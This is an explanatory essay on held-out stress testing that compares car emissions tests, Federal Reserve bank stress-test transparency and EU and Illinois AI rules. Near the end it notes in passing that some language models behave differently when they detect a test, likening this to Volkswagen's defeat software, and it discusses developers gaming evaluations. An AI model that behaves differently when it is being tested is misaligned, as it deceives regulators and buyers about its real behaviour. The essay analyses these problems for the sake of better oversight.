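European regulators faced a larger gap. They used to approve a car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The Euro 6 standard, which applied to the newest diesel cars, limited nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the UK's Department for Transport tested diesel cars on the road in 2016, the Euro 6 models averaged 500 milligrams per kilometre, more than six times the limit they had met in the laboratory.

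Volkswagen had installed software that detected the laboratory test and turned the emissions controls down at other times. The UK programme found no such software in other makers' cars. Most of the gap between those cars' results inside and outside the laboratory came from controls that worked well under laboratory conditions but were less active in others, such as cooler weather. As with the coding agents' hidden tests, a large gap did not by itself show that anyone had cheated.

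The European Union added an on-road test, which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. Testers fix portable measuring equipment to the car and drive for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The published rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, but not an exact route or pattern of speeds. Carmakers therefore know what kind of test to expect but cannot tune a car to a particular run.

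In exchange, regulators set the on-road limit above the laboratory limit, at first at 2.1 times, or 168 milligrams, and later at 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams. Part of this margin allowed for errors in the portable equipment. A later EU law also requires national authorities to check at least one car already on sale for every 40,000 new registrations, so that approval does not rest only on cars the maker supplied.

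### The Federal Reserve's models

Bank supervisors in the United States have moved the other way, towards telling banks more. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began annual stress tests of large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–09. It describes a severe recession and uses 21 linked models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The result helps to decide how much *capital* (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold, measured against its assets weighted by risk:

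buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the imagined recession and plans dividends worth 0.5% would need a 3.5% buffer on top of the ordinary minimum.

The Federal Reserve already published the scenarios each February, along with general descriptions of its models, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result. Bank groups sued over this in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the models in full, including their equations and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.

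The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives several reasons for publishing the models. Academics, analysts and banks could find faults in them. Banks could plan their capital better if they knew how a new line of business would affect the result, and might then lend more. Investors could judge each bank's risks more accurately. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also made a fairness argument. ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs, quotes her criticism of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", and *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that she thinks publication would strengthen due process.

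Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposal. He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of loans, and both the model and the bank predict a 6% loss on them in a severe recession. For another type of loan, the model predicts a 4% loss but the bank predicts 8%. If the bank switches to those loans, its required capital falls because the model's projected loss drops from $600 million to $400 million, even though the bank's own estimate of its loss rises to $800 million.

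Barr's second main objection is stagnation. If every important change needs a round of public comment, the models may fall behind as banks invent new products. Banks would also object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour. And if banks copy the official models instead of building their own, they could all miss the same risk or crowd into the same assets. He adds that the Federal Reserve cannot undo publication if it proves to be a mistake, and notes that the proposal acknowledges gaming will increase but does not try to estimate its effect on capital.

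Part of the dispute was about the models' content, which is a separate issue from secrecy because a model can be strict or lenient whether or not it is published. Barr calculated that the new models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 and 2025 tests. Changes to the bank income model would offset most of that, but he doubted the offset would last, because it relies partly on the banks' own estimates.

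Critics of the proposal also have a historical example. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bowman about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large US mortgage companies. From 2002 their regulator ran stress tests on them, and the law required it to disclose the models and scenarios. The companies kept passing until the government took them over in September 2008, at a cost of $187.5 billion. According to the letter, the tests also relied on outdated assumptions, so the example cannot show that disclosure made the tests fail. But disclosure did not get the assumptions corrected in time, which counts against the hope that public scrutiny keeps models accurate.

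The letter also mentions that the official scenarios had generally assumed that interest rates fall in a crisis. But the US banking turmoil of spring 2023 came after rates had risen sharply. Keeping the models secret would not have solved this problem, because a bank could still have been tested every year without facing a sharp rise in rates.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave each bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Bowman said waiting would allow the board to correct deficiencies first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The Federal Reserve (2026) still ran the test in June and reported that all 32 banks would stay above their minimum capital in a hypothetical recession with 10% unemployment and a 30% fall in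 house prices. The results did not change any bank's capital requirement.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6 to 1. The rules are largely those proposed in 2025. TNOnline's Brazilian account of the announcement, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, says that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and that the worse result will count. From 2028 the buffer will reflect the average of a bank's last two tests.

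The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly movement in requirements without materially altering their total. Averaging alone could do that, because if results vary independently around a stable level, the yearly change in a two-year average is typically half the yearly change in single results. But averaging also delays the response to new risks. A bank whose result jumps from 3% to 5% because it has taken new risks would at first have a buffer of only 4%.

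Barr again voted no. The bank groups told the court on 3 December that they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The politics are settled for now, but there are no results yet from which to measure gaming, because the 2027 test will be the first to use models that banks have seen in full and commented on.

### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets two relevant duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 9 requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance.

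Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A voluntary EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it commit to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and, in many cases, to evaluation by independent outsiders.

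| Rule | Does it require stressors the developer has not seen? | Who chooses them? | When does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | The provider, guided by any technical standards | Before sale and throughout use, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No, though adversarial testers may find some | The provider | Since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | No, though outside evaluators may use some | The company and its outside evaluators | Before release and at later updates, for companies that sign |

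A company could therefore comply with Article 15 by testing its system only under conditions it had trained for, provided the system was robust enough for its purpose. Providers of most kinds of high-risk system also assess their own compliance. Technical standards may include more specific tests, but developers can prepare for any test in a published standard.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can go further and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied. Those experts could test the model under conditions the developer had never seen. However, this power is for investigating particular cases and does not make such testing a routine step before release.

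Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An audit can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly, but it need not include any stressor the developer hasn't seen. It becomes a held-out test only if the auditor is allowed to choose new conditions and run the system under them.

### What a requirement could add

A required test would give buyers evidence from someone who does not profit from a good score. Standard scores are a poor guide when buyers compare strong candidates, as the robot models' results showed when the camera moved. Buyers could run such tests themselves, but small hospitals and warehouses rarely have the staff, and every buyer would repeat the same work.

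A requirement could also change what developers work on. A company that pays for robustness that nobody measures gets no credit for it, and may lose sales to a rival that spent the same money on the published benchmark. This is the multitask problem occurring between companies instead of within one system. The IIHS record supports this argument, because passenger protection improved once carmakers could earn a rating for it.

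The value of a required stress test depends a good deal on keeping part of it unknown to developers, for instance by drawing stressors at random from a long list. Developers who know exactly what will be tested have little reason to prepare for anything else.

### Costs and errors

The work needed for held-out stress tests depends largely on the system being tested. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 275 tasks under standard conditions and under each of ten stressors, for a total of 3,025 runs. A computer can finish these in hours for a text model, but a robot that needs five minutes of supervision per run would take up about 252 hours of someone's time. Writing fresh tasks and checking that people can do them may take more work than either, and each significant update to the system could require repeating the process.

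IIHS explains that it reduced its own costs by letting makers submit data from passenger-side crashes they had staged themselves, with occasional audits. This let more cars compete for the award, but it made the test less of a surprise, because a maker could repeat the crash privately until the car did well and then submit that result.

Unfair surprise is a more serious objection when failing the test keeps a product off the market. A company can reasonably complain if it learns of a standard only by failing it. One answer, based on the on-road emissions test, is to publish the required behaviour, the range of conditions and the scoring method, and withhold only the particular cases. A developer would know that the camera may move by up to 20 centimetres, but not where it will be. This would make the test fairer but less demanding, because it would no longer show how the system handles conditions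 outside the published range.

A hidden test may also be wrong, as many of the original FrontierMath problems were. A regulator that had made passing that test a condition of sale could have rejected a system for giving correct answers. An appeals process can limit the damage. The evaluator can show the developer the failed cases in confidence, let independent experts decide whether they were fair, and then retire them. Each appeal therefore leaves fewer hidden cases to test with.

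Passing can also create false confidence, as it did with the mortgage companies. Because a regulator requires the test, buyers may assume that a pass covers all conditions when it covers perhaps ten. Publishing the list of conditions after each round, with the score for each, would at least let buyers see what was not tested.

Pass marks are the hardest part to justify. Suppose a regulator requires 90% under a stressor and uses 200 independent tasks. By chance, a system whose true success rate is 92% would fail about 12% of the time, and one whose true rate is 88% would pass about 23% of the time. Using more tasks would reduce both errors but would not justify choosing 90%. In car crash tests, engineers can link the forces on a dummy to the risk of injury, but few AI tests have a comparable link between a score and harm.

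### Passing, disclosing or volunteering

A legislator could make passing compulsory, make testing and publication compulsory without a pass mark, or leave both to the market.

Requiring systems to pass a held-out stress test makes sense where people agree on what to measure and what level is tolerable. Nitrogen oxide emissions are a single quantity with a legal limit, and even there regulators began with a generous margin. Some narrow AI uses might qualify, such as detecting a person in front of a machine under any lighting. A general-purpose model has too many uses for one pass mark to suit them all, and a strict mark would give its developer a strong reason to train for the test.

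Compulsory testing with disclosure puts less weight on any single number. The Federal Reserve did something close to this in 2026, when it published its stress test results without changing capital requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr had wanted a more permanent change, setting capital levels separately from the test results and tailoring them more closely to each bank. When a result has smaller consequences for a company, the company gains less by gaming it and the tester can try unusual conditions more freely. Disclosure works only if somebody acts on it, though. Buyers can refuse a weak system, but the people it affects, such as job applicants, usually cannot.

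Voluntary testing has worked better than one might expect. No law requires carmakers to earn IIHS crash ratings, but the ratings work because IIHS can buy a car and crash it without the maker's permission, buyers understand a four-level rating, and makers want the award. Outside evaluators can often test a released AI product in the same way, but before release they need access from the developer, who can refuse or set the terms.

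The evidence best supports requiring held-out stress tests, and disclosure of their results, only for systems whose failure could seriously hurt people, with an independent body choosing the test cases. A pass mark could be added for particular uses after several rounds of testing, once it is clear what good systems achieve and which failures matter. For a parcel classifier, the buyer's own test is probably enough. This judgement rests mostly on evidence from other industries, because no government has yet required such tests of AI systems for long enough to measure the result.

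### Where the comparison with cars and banks fails

Cars crash in a fairly small number of familiar ways. Once IIHS had tested the left front corner, the right front corner was an obvious next step. There is no such natural list of the conditions a general-purpose AI system may meet, so a random draw from the regulator's list covers a much smaller share of what could go wrong.

Cars also change less often than AI models. The Forester's marginal rating on the passenger's side carried forward through the 2018 model year because the relevant structure had not changed. A developer can update an AI model every few weeks, and even compressing a model can change many of its answers. A law would have to define which updates require a new test, and developers would have a reason to keep their changes just below the threshold for retesting.

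Held-out tests may be harder to keep secret for AI systems than for cars, because a developer that runs the system on its own computers could see the test cases. Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test, which an ordinary car body cannot do. The Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests is a closer parallel, and it suggests that regulators should also examine systems in ordinary use.

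AI tests also differ from bank stress tests in what the evaluator can observe. The Federal Reserve cannot put a bank through a recession, so it calculates what would happen. That calculation was the hidden part of its test, so a bank that disagreed with the result could not check whether the fault was its own or the model's. An AI evaluator can run the actual system and afterwards show exactly which task it failed. It can also publish the whole scoring method and keep only the cases private, so the banks' complaint about due process has less force against a well-run AI test. Barr's warning about gaming also applies differently, because a bank can work out its result from a published loss model and scenario, but robot developers cannot learn from a published scoring rule which cases they will face.

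IIHS could also compare its car safety ratings with deaths in police-reported crashes over nine years, but AI regulators have no comparable records linking a system's stress scores to its later failures. To tell whether the systems that passed were safer, they would need to start collecting such records when any requirement took effect.
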